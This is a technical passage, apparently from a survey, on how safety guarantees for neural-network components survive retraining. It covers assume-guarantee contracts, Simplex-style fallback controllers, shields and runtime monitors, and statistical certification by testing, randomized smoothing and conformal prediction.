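- An assumption, for example a sensor manufacturer's specification, for which the user states the probability.

To combine the contracts, ScenicProver adds up the probabilities of failure. If the contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, then

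P(both hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)] = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

For example, if the vision system fails on at most 2% of trips and the brakes on at most 1%, then at least one of them fails on at most 3% of trips, whether or not the failures are related. Heavy rain might blind the camera and lengthen the braking distance on the same trips, which would bring the total below 3%. Multiplying 0.98 by 0.99 would suggest that at least 97.02% of trips have no failure, but the true figure could be as low as 97% if the two failures always happened on different trips.

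Because the failure probabilities are added together, a system with many parts needs each part to be very reliable. If ten parts each fail on up to 1% of trips, the system is guaranteed to work on at least 90% of trips. With a hundred such parts, the sum reaches 100% and there is no guarantee. All the probabilities must also refer to the same mix of conditions, so a vision network's 99% from sunny California can't be used in the calculation for a car in Norway.

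The main case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accuracy to 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

When the radar and the laser are both within their specifications, the median of the three readings is accurate whatever the camera's reading is. If the camera's reading is above or below both of the others, the median is whichever of those two is closer to it. If it lies between them, the median is the camera's reading, which must then be accurate too. A developer could therefore replace the camera's network with any other, however inaccurate, and this part of the proof would still hold.

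These favourable conditions make up 35% of the scenes, and ScenicProver counts them as passed without simulating them. It spent all eight hours of its testing time on the other 65%. The combined results showed that the distance estimate is accurate in at least 95.59% of scenes. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99%. The probabilities of failure are then at most 4.41% and 1%, which leaves at least 94.59% for the whole system. Eight hours of testing without the manufacturers' guarantees gave only 91.55%, a figure the tool passed within 15 minutes when it used them.

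No regulator would accept a car that might get too close to the one in front in 5% of encounters. The true rate may well be lower, because the tests counted as a failure every scene in which the estimate was off by more than 0.1 metres, and most such errors needn't bring the cars too close. The result is also little evidence about learned components, because the simulated camera has no trained network and only adds random noise to the true distance. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to later work.

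A second case study, on a drone that flies along a wall in wind, gave tighter bounds. The drone had no failures in 1,738 simulations of the harder conditions, and the guarantee reached 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing in all conditions. The researchers spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, but the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements itself and uses Lean to check every proof.

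If developers retrain one part, they have to repeat only the tests and proofs that involve it. With a new camera network in the braking system, they would have to repeat the simulations in bad weather and behind narrow vehicles, but not the proofs about the median, the throttle or the good conditions.

### A dose controller that is safe indefinitely

Closed-loop verifiers cover a few seconds, but a patient on antibiotics needs protection for days. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) obtains a guarantee without a time limit by dividing the work between a network verifier and a proof assistant.

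Vancomycin treats severe infections but damages the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In the case study, a small network with two hidden layers chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In a standard simple model, a dose D adds the following concentration after a time t:

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

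Here kₐ and kₑ describe how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is a volume that depends on the patient. The concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose D, so it equals K × D for some constant K.

The contract for the network is that, for every concentration c up to the limit,

c + K × (the dose for c) ≤ limit.

If the limit is 20 and the blood already contains 14, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak. Checking only one dose ahead is enough, provided each dose comes no earlier than the peak of the previous one. All earlier doses have then peaked, so the amount they contribute can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

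Sirman and colleagues proved this in the proof assistant Rocq for any controller that satisfies the rule. The rule involves only sums and multiplication by constants, so the network verifier Marabou can check whether the network satisfies it. The language Vehicle connects Marabou to Rocq. A hospital that retrained the network would have to run Marabou again but could keep the Rocq proof. The same is true for a patient with different values of kₐ, kₑ and V. Sirman and colleagues expect the method to work for any drug taken by mouth. They name VerSAILLE as the closest earlier work. It also derives a rule for the network from a proof about the whole system, and its developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

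Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the verifier and the proof assistant is the weak point. As in the car example, the proof assistant has to accept the verifier's result without checking it. The result enters Rocq as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Marabou can produce certificates, but Vehicle doesn't pass them on to Rocq.

The two programs also differ in what they can express. Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, which would have made the translated rule too weak in this case. The team therefore split the rule. Up to 99% of the limit, the network must satisfy a slightly stricter version. Above that, it must give a dose so small that the proof treats it as zero. A real device would have to withhold such doses.

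As published, the theorem also adds up only the doses the controller gives and leaves out any drug already in the blood before treatment. The one-dose-ahead argument should cover that drug too if the controller measures the actual total.

The guarantee covers only overdoses. A network that gave hardly any vancomycin would still satisfy it, and the patient might die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on synthetic data and did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

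### What certification does with reused parts

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, has its own version of a contract. It lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier records its assumptions about the vehicle and about the safety requirements the part must meet. A carmaker that installs the part has to show that these assumptions hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, someone has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

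For the vision network at the start of this section, the supplier would state the accuracy of 2 metres and the lighting, weather and camera position it assumed. This is assume-guarantee reasoning written in prose. Engineers judge whether the assumptions match, and the argument depends on the list of assumptions being complete. If the supplier forgot to mention the height of the camera, the carmaker would not know to check it.

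ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A developer who follows it gets evidence only about the network and still needs a contract or other argument to connect the network's robustness to the vehicle's safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 that includes formal methods among the possible ways to show that a trained model behaves stably. The paper covers only models whose weights stay fixed after approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in flight. An airline supplier that retrains a network on the ground has a different model from the approved one and needs new evidence for it.

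The amount of new evidence needed depends on how the supplier organised the existing evidence. Vin and colleagues note that certification in civil aviation and defence already relies on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that combine proofs, tests and reasonable assumptions. ScenicProver generates an assurance case automatically, listing the proof, test or assumption that supports each claim. In the braking system's assurance case, the entry for the brakes is marked "assumed", so an inspector can see that they still need testing.

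## Can a safety proof hold whatever the network has learned?

In the emergency braking system, one part of the proof held for every possible camera network. Engineers can also make a proof that holds for every possible network used as a controller. They put a simple mechanism between the network and the machine to override unsafe commands, then prove that the machine is safe for every command the network could output. Retraining can't break this proof because it assumes nothing about the network's weights.

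### Using a program that nobody can verify

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but its program is short enough to verify. A much faster program may be too complicated to verify, but it can still be used safely. A small verified module lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the program finishes, the module checks the order in one pass through the list. If the order is wrong or the program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

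The result is always a correctly sorted list. The proof covers every fast program, and Sha points out that it would even cover a person sorting by hand.

It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha therefore checks a weaker condition, that a simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. This approach, the Simplex architecture, combines an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions neural networks and human pilots as possible complex controllers.

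Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software that was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Engineers who use this design have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the decision module, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works despite the faults the engineers have allowed for. The integrity theorem of a verified kernel such as seL4 can help with the first of these.

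In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the network and to retrain it during operation, correcting the behaviour that caused the switch. The system stays safe even if the retraining makes the network worse, because the decision module still checks the network's commands.

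### A braking rule for every controller

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a theorem about a train that has to stop before a fixed point on the track. It applies equally to a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions. The controller may accelerate only if

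vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers while accelerating until the next decision. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. If the condition fails, the car brakes.

The proof shows that the car can always stop in time, that is, v²/(2B) ≤ d. This has to be true at the start. If the car accelerates, the rule ensures that it is still true at the next decision. If the car brakes for a time t, its stopping distance and its distance to the obstacle both shrink by vt − Bt²/2, so the inequality remains true. A car that can stop in time hasn't hit the obstacle, and since this car always can, it never hits the obstacle.

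For a car at 20 m/s with a braking rate of 5 m/s², an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the calculation is as follows:

- The car covers 2.01 metres before the next decision.
- It then travels at 20.2 m/s and needs 40.8 metres to stop.
- It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away.

A truck that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 53.0 metres. It doesn't need a new proof, because the theorem holds for all positive values of A, B and T. Its engineers only have to insert the correct braking rate and confirm that the truck achieves it.

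Here nobody has to examine a new controller, which could be a network of any size. By contrast, a verifier has to check the contract for the car in a crosswind again for each new controller.

### Shields

Many safety rules concern the order and timing of actions and can't be reduced to a formula for distance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore compute the protective mechanism, or "shield", automatically. They designed it for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, so it also has to prevent accidents during training.

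One example is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

The shield has to account for how the water level can change after the valve switches. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds, so the shield keeps the valve open while the level is below 4 litres.

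An algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It identifies the states from which the environment could force a violation, and the shield forbids every action that might lead to one of those states. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the learner and the shield together never break the rules, whatever the learner does, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it would be dangerous in some environment that fits the model. Both proofs assume that the model includes everything the real environment can do. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at a level of 93 could add 9 litres and flood the tank.

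The theorem applies to the network and the shield together. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the learner receives the reward for the replacement, training doesn't discourage the unsafe action. Penalizing the learner for such actions doesn't guarantee that it stops choosing them either. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training. If a developer moves only the network to another machine, the guarantee no longer applies.

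### Monitors that also check the model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) derives two monitors from a proof like the one about braking. The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action, and the model monitor checks afterwards whether the machine moved as the equations predicted. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² should be travelling at 19.5 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If it is still travelling at 19.7 m/s, its brakes achieve only 3 m/s², so the model is wrong.

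They prove that every state the learner reaches is safe, during training and for any learning algorithm, if the environment behaves as modelled and the learner can observe the complete state directly. KeYmaera X, the proof assistant they use, produces the monitors and a proof that they check the right conditions, so no one has to translate the theorem into monitoring code by hand.

The model monitor can detect an error only after it has had an effect, and by then the car may be too close to stop. Once the monitor detects an error, Fulton and Platzer let the learner choose any action, including those the controller monitor would have forbidden, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the permitted ones.

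### When the premises fail

These proofs don't depend on the network's weights, but they rely more heavily on the environment model. The table shows how far away an obstacle must be before a car at 20 m/s may accelerate.

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Car in the example above | 42.8 m |
| Distance reading up to 0.5 m too high | 43.3 m, as measured |
| Speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too low | 44.9 m |
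| Obstacle approaching at up to 2 m/s | 51.1 m |
| A decision every 0.5 seconds | 54.4 m |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 70.0 m |

If the error in the distance reading has a known limit, engineers can simply add that limit to the required distance. An error in the speed has a larger effect, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) allows for sensor error in its proofs about wheeled robots by letting a reading take any value within a stated range of the true value. A robot with a more accurate sensor therefore doesn't necessarily need a new proof.

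If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, nobody can prove such a limit for every image. If the network misses a parked lorry 40 metres ahead and reports 200 metres of free road, the rule permits the car to accelerate towards the lorry. The theorem remains true because it is about the real distance, but it no longer guarantees the car's safety. That guarantee holds for any network that chooses the car's actions, provided the distance measurement is accurate enough. Engineers can give the monitor a separate sensor that doesn't rely on learning, such as radar. Otherwise they need a contract for the perception network or a statistical limit on its error.

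The experiments with shields avoided this problem. In one, Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent to play the submarine game Seaquest from images of the screen. Their shield, which made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real submarine has gauges for both, but a car has no gauge for the distance to a pedestrian. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore includes separate safety specifications for vision systems in its research programme, which raises again the problem of defining the images.

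Wrong assumptions about braking are just as dangerous. If the rule assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², a car that accelerates 42.8 metres from the obstacle and brakes fully from the next decision on would hit it at about 46 km/h.

Moving obstacles require a different theorem. The 2016 study of ground robots proves that a robot comes to a full stop before any collision if no obstacle exceeds a known maximum speed. This property, called passive safety, still allows an obstacle to run into a stationary robot. A stronger version also leaves obstacles enough room to stop, but it requires further assumptions about how hard they can brake and how quickly they react.

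Every proof of this kind also needs a fallback that works from the current state. If a child steps onto the road 15 metres ahead of a car that needs 40 metres to stop, the theorem doesn't apply, because its starting condition is false. Fulton and Platzer excluded from their tests all starting states in which even full braking would end in a crash.

A car's fallback is usually to stop, but an aircraft can't do that in the air. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the fallback controller. In its simulations, groups of F-16 fighters flown by neural-network controllers provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The fallback can therefore be a learned component too, and the proof depends on the checks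 and on the model of the aircraft.

The switching rule also limits reuse because, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design it for each use case. A more general method is to calculate during operation which states the machine could reach. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), an autonomous vehicle switches to its safety controller when its reachable states overlap with an obstacle or with the reachable states of another vehicle. The vehicle needs no precomputed formula, but the calculations have to finish within a fraction of a second. Feng and colleagues also note that most such calculations give guarantees only for a limited time ahead.

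### What the protection costs

A mechanism that overrules the network can also overrule good commands. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded learners still did at least as well as unshielded ones, and often learned faster because they didn't waste time on fatal mistakes. But the tests were small simulations, such as robots on grids of up to 15 by 9 squares, where the model could be exact.

Fulton and Platzer's results are less clear. They trained a simple learner to follow another car and then tested it from 12,848 starting states. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

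| Learner | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| With monitors, disturbed environment | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem requires, but the protected car lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's figures show that it fell behind more often than a car using ordinary learning, although they write that it did so less often. The monitors mostly turned crashes into failures to keep up. They don't fully explain the poor following, since the unprotected learner followed steadily from even fewer states, and a better learning algorithm might do well with the same monitors. The theorem doesn't require the car to follow at all, so a car that always drops back satisfies it.

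In the disturbed environment, the distance between the cars had a 5% probability of suddenly shrinking by 2 units. The model doesn't include such jumps, and a few crashes occurred again. In a further test, the number of crashes rose from 3 to 41 when the probability was raised from 5% to 50%. A learner that Fulton and Platzer rewarded for returning to conditions the model describes crashed 34 times at 50%.

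Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe another drawback they found in their work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They built verified fallback controllers for vehicles, including one intended to keep experimental aircraft inside a test range. They then recognised that the fallback and the primary controller could work against each other, leaving the vehicle making little progress towards its goal. For instance, the primary controller might keep heading for a gap while the fallback keeps turning the vehicle away. The laboratory therefore began a second project to verify small neural controllers directly, which requires a new proof after each retraining.

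Cautious parameters also cause needless interventions. If an engineer sets the braking rate to 3 m/s² to allow for rain, the car waits for 70.0 metres of free road even on dry days, when 42.8 metres would be enough. Feng and colleagues reduce these interventions by letting the system measure how well its brakes work. In one of their models, a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield uses the worst values of θ and φ still possible, and narrows the range as measurements come in.

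For the car, suppose that φ is zero and θ lies between 0.6 and 1. The brakes then achieve at least 3 m/s², and the car needs 70.0 metres. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 4.5 m/s² and 47.3 metres are enough. The theorem covers every range for θ and φ, so it doesn't need a new proof when the ranges change. Feng and colleagues also require that narrowing a range never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

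The measurements are noisy, so the resulting guarantee holds only with a stated probability. It also assumes that θ stays constant, which is false if a dry road has an icy patch. Another of their models allows an unknown influence, such as the slope of a railway line, to vary along the route, but only if it changes gradually and engineers know a limit on how quickly it changes.

### Guarantees built into the network

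A developer can also restrict the network's structure so that it has the desired property whatever its weights are. The untidy network, for example, never outputs less than 0.07 because its last three weights are positive. If the training program stores each of these weights as the square of another number, retraining cannot make them negative. If the final constant is also fixed at 0.07, the guarantee holds after any retraining.

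If all the weights are non-negative, not just the last ones, the network is monotonic. When an input rises, weighted sums with such weights never fall, and neither does a ReLU, so the output can't fall either. A monotonic network that sets a car's speed from the distance to an obstacle would never set a higher speed because the obstacle is closer.

A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so only the weights can magnify a change in the input. If training scales down each layer's weight matrix until it can't magnify any change, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and moving the input by ε moves each score by at most ε. If a classifier's top score leads by more than 2ε, its answer is therefore the same for every input within ε of the original. Checking local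 robustness then takes one run of the network instead of a search, but the check has to be repeated after retraining because the lead may have changed.

Both restrictions exclude useful functions. The small network used in earlier examples computes the distance between x₁ and x₂. As x₁ rises, this distance falls and then rises, so no monotonic network can compute it. A braking controller with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change its command by at most 1 m/s² per metre of distance, so it needs at least 5 metres to go from no braking to full braking. A larger constant shortens this minimum distance but weakens the guarantee.

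More importantly, these restrictions only concern how outputs at different inputs relate to each other. A network that always commands full acceleration is monotonic and has a Lipschitz constant of zero. To rule it out by structure alone, a developer could add a final layer that caps the acceleration at the largest value the braking rule permits. That layer is a shield inside the network and relies on the same information about distance and brakes. Rounding can also break a structural guarantee slightly, as it did when it made the program for SoftSign decrease.

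### Robots controlled by foundation models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into a robot's movements. They are far too big for the verifiers described earlier, but a mechanism that checks only their commands doesn't have to analyse them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends the Simplex architecture for this reason. The model proposes actions and keeps control only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions still hold.

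Several groups have built such layers with control barrier functions, which assign each state a number that is at least zero as long as the state is safe. For the car, the number could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, d − v²/(2B). At each step, a filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the number from falling below zero. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Hu and others use this method to stop a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model from colliding with objects, and Brunke and others apply it to rules that depend on what the objects are. "Don't carry water over a laptop" would be such a rule. The filter can enforce it exactly, but the system must first recognise the laptop.

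*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes FEARL, a system that explicitly separates a large model from a small safety module. The large model processes the images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to the module. The module also receives direct measurements, such as the robot's position and distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the final action. The verifier looks for regions of measurements in which the module acts safely for all values of the large model's numbers within a given range. Within those regions, a developer could replace the large model without a new proof as long as the new model's numbers stay in that range, but changing the safety module would require a new proof.

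The FEARL team moved its indoor navigation system to a physical robot without retraining. The proof about the module still holds on the robot if the weights and arithmetic are the same. The robot's safety also depends on its laser scanner and its response to commands. The method suits rules about collisions and boundaries, which can be stated in terms of a few measurements.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses one learned filter for rules that users state in words when they deploy the robot. The filter receives the rule as text and intervenes when an action might break it. The study also tested how well eleven vision-language models judge whether a robot has violated a rule. The filter could serve many robots and many rules, including some that were not in its training data. But a proof that covers every controller requires a correct filter, and this one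 is itself a large learned component that nobody has verified.

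## What do statistical guarantees offer, and when do they carry over to another system?

The braking rule keeps a car safe only if the car measures distances accurately, and nobody can prove that a camera network does so for every image. Engineers can still test a network of any size on a sample of images and estimate how often it will be wrong, but the estimate depends on how they collected the sample.

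### Where chance comes in

A trained network usually isn't random. With fixed weights and fixed arithmetic, it gives the same output every time it receives the same image. The chance lies in which images it receives. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, set the two kinds of claim side by side. A proof establishes that

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

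and a statistical guarantee establishes that

for a random x from D, ψ(f(x)) holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

D is a probability distribution, so it specifies which inputs can occur and how often. The second claim allows failures as long as they are rare under D.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's failure rate as the sum of the probabilities, in use, of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. Software engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same measure for the chance that a system fails when it is called on.

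The same network can have different failure rates when it is used in different conditions. Suppose it misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 10% of a fleet's encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the failure rate is about 0.0011. If 60% do, as in a fleet of night taxis, the rate is about 0.006.

### What a clean test record shows

If a network fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 0.0497. A network with a failure rate of 0.001 or more therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so an engineer who observes 3,000 passes and no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. In general, the number of consecutive passes needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the target failure rate.

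| Failure rate below | Tests without a failure | Duration at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| One in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Each test also needs a new image and someone who knows the right answer, so the last row is not achievable with real photographs.

A car with a failure rate of at most 0.001 per decision could still fail on every trip, because it makes many decisions on each one. Adding up the probabilities of failure, as ScenicProver does for the parts of a system, gives an upper bound of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 on the probability of a failure in a thousand decisions. For example, if each trip consists of a thousand decisions and crosses one bridge whose shadow the network always misreads, only one decision in a thousand is wrong, but every trip includes an error. If failures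 were independent, at least about 37% of trips would be free of them, but a clean test record doesn't show that they are independent.

Engineers can avoid this problem by treating a whole trip as one test. Three hundred trips without a failure then show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate per trip is below 1%, however the failures within a trip are related. The trips must still be independent of each other, so 300 drives along the same street on the same morning provide much weaker evidence.

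Retraining makes the test record obsolete because the tests were run with the old weights. But engineers can keep the labeled images, and running a new network on 3,000 of them may take only minutes. The new record counts only if those images had no influence on the new network. If engineers retrained the network to correct its mistakes on them, a clean record is weak evidence. Using the images to choose between candidates also weakens the evidence. If engineers test 20 finished networks on the same images and want the bound of 0.001 to hold for whichever ones pass, each network may have at most a 0.25% chance of passing when it exceeds the bound. This takes about 6,000 tests instead of 3,000.

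### Randomized smoothing

Random tests offer little protection against someone who searches for failures. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that image classifiers can be very accurate on random test images and still give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to see. Their method uses random samples to get a guarantee against every small change.

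Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose f assigns the noisy copies to class A with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every change to x whose total (Euclidean) size is less than

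R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Engineers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33, so the radius R is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by about 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

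The theorem works because a change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the change is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier f would suffer most from such a move. It has a straight boundary between the classes, at right angles to the change. For that classifier, a change of size d lowers the probability of class A to

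Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of size 0.5 can lower the winning class's probability from 0.99 to about 0.91. The probability can fall to one half, where another class could win, only if the change reaches a size of 1.16.

This theorem holds for every classifier f, so it still applies after retraining, and engineers only have to estimate p_A for the new weights. They generate the noise themselves, so they know the sample comes from the right distribution and can make it as large as they like. If they collect the sample by running the deployed program, the estimate includes the effect of the program's rounding errors, although a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise.

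The method needs a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. They accepted a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate, and at that level of confidence the radius can't exceed about 4σ, even if all the copies get the same answer. A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The classifier they chose for a radius of 0.5 was right on about 67% of the unaltered photographs, and on 49% it was right with a certificate of at least that radius. For the classifier they chose for a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. The certificates apply only to g, so a developer who deploys f without the noise has no guarantee.

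### Reusing the samples after an update

If a developer compresses f, each image needs a new certificate. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reduce the work with a tool called IRS. It estimates an upper limit ζ on the probability that the old and the new network disagree about a noisy copy of x. The new network then assigns the copies to class A with probability at least p_A − ζ, and the radius is

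σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

Converting the weights of one 110-layer network to 8-bit integers gave an average ζ of 0.009. With ζ = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.61. The loss is larger when p_A is close to 1. For p_A = 0.99, the radius would fall from 1.16 to 1.03. IRS therefore estimates p_A from scratch in such cases.

Estimating ζ takes fewer samples than estimating p_A because proportions near zero are easier to estimate precisely than proportions near one half. For an error of half a percentage point at 99% confidence, engineers need 41,500 samples if the true proportion is 0.05 and 216,900 if it is 0.5. IRS also stores the random seeds from the first certification, so it can recreate the same noise and compare the new network's answers with the recorded old ones without running the old network again.

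In the best case, the time to certify 500 images fell from 2.91 to 0.71 hours for the same average radius. The table shows average speeds relative to starting from scratch.

| Images and noise level | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 5% of weights removed | 10% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
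| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On ImageNet, removing a fifth of the weights made reuse slower than starting again. Large random changes had a similar effect on the reuse of saved trees of cases. Reuse also helps only when time is short, because a developer who can use more than about 70% of the original number of samples gets larger radii by starting again.

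IRS makes weaker assumptions about the two networks than methods for transferring proofs do. Differential verification has to bound the largest difference between their outputs, while IRS only requires that they rarely disagree. The theorem doesn't depend on the networks' nodes or layers, so it would apply even to a fully retrained network with a different layout. But two separately trained networks may not agree often enough on noisy images, and Ugare and colleagues tested only compressed versions of the same network.

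### Conformal prediction

Smoothing deals with changes to one image at a time. Conformal prediction can bound a network's error on new images from its errors on old ones.

Suppose engineers run the network on 999 images for which they measured the true distance to an obstacle. They sort its errors from smallest to largest and use the 990th, 1.8 metres, as a limit. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, its error will be within the limit with probability at least 99%, because that error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 990 of those places are within the limit. With m old errors and a permitted failure probability of ε, the limit is the error at place (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

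This works for any network, though a poor one gets a larger limit. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 images, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. It fails if the first 999 images are from summer and the new one shows snow.

The 99% is also an average over all kinds of images. If 2% of them show fog, the 99% would still hold if the network exceeded the limit in half of the foggy images and in no others. Engineers could also set the limit too low because, by chance, their 999 images produced unusually small errors. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state two probabilities. With 8,000 samples and the second-largest error as the limit, there is 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of new cases are within the limit. If engineers instead use the largest of 3,000 errors, the confidence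 that at least 99.9% of new cases are within the limit is 95%, the same as the confidence in a 99.9% success rate after 3,000 tests without a failure.

### Statistics inside a verifier

Some verifiers now use conformal prediction for networks that are too large for a proof. Kaulen and colleagues report that the NNV team added it to their tool for VNN-COMP 2025, next to NNV's ordinary methods. Hashemi and colleagues, who include members of that team, applied it to networks that label every pixel of an image. Such a network may give 691,200 labels for one image, so separate guarantees for each pixel would add up to nothing. They bound all the outputs together:

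1. Alter the image at random 4,000 times within stated limits, run the network on each version, and compute the smallest convex shape that contains all the outputs.
2. Repeat this with 8,000 new random versions and measure how far each output lies from the shape.
3. Use conformal prediction to limit that distance, and enlarge the shape accordingly.
4. Check which pixels keep their label throughout the enlarged shape.

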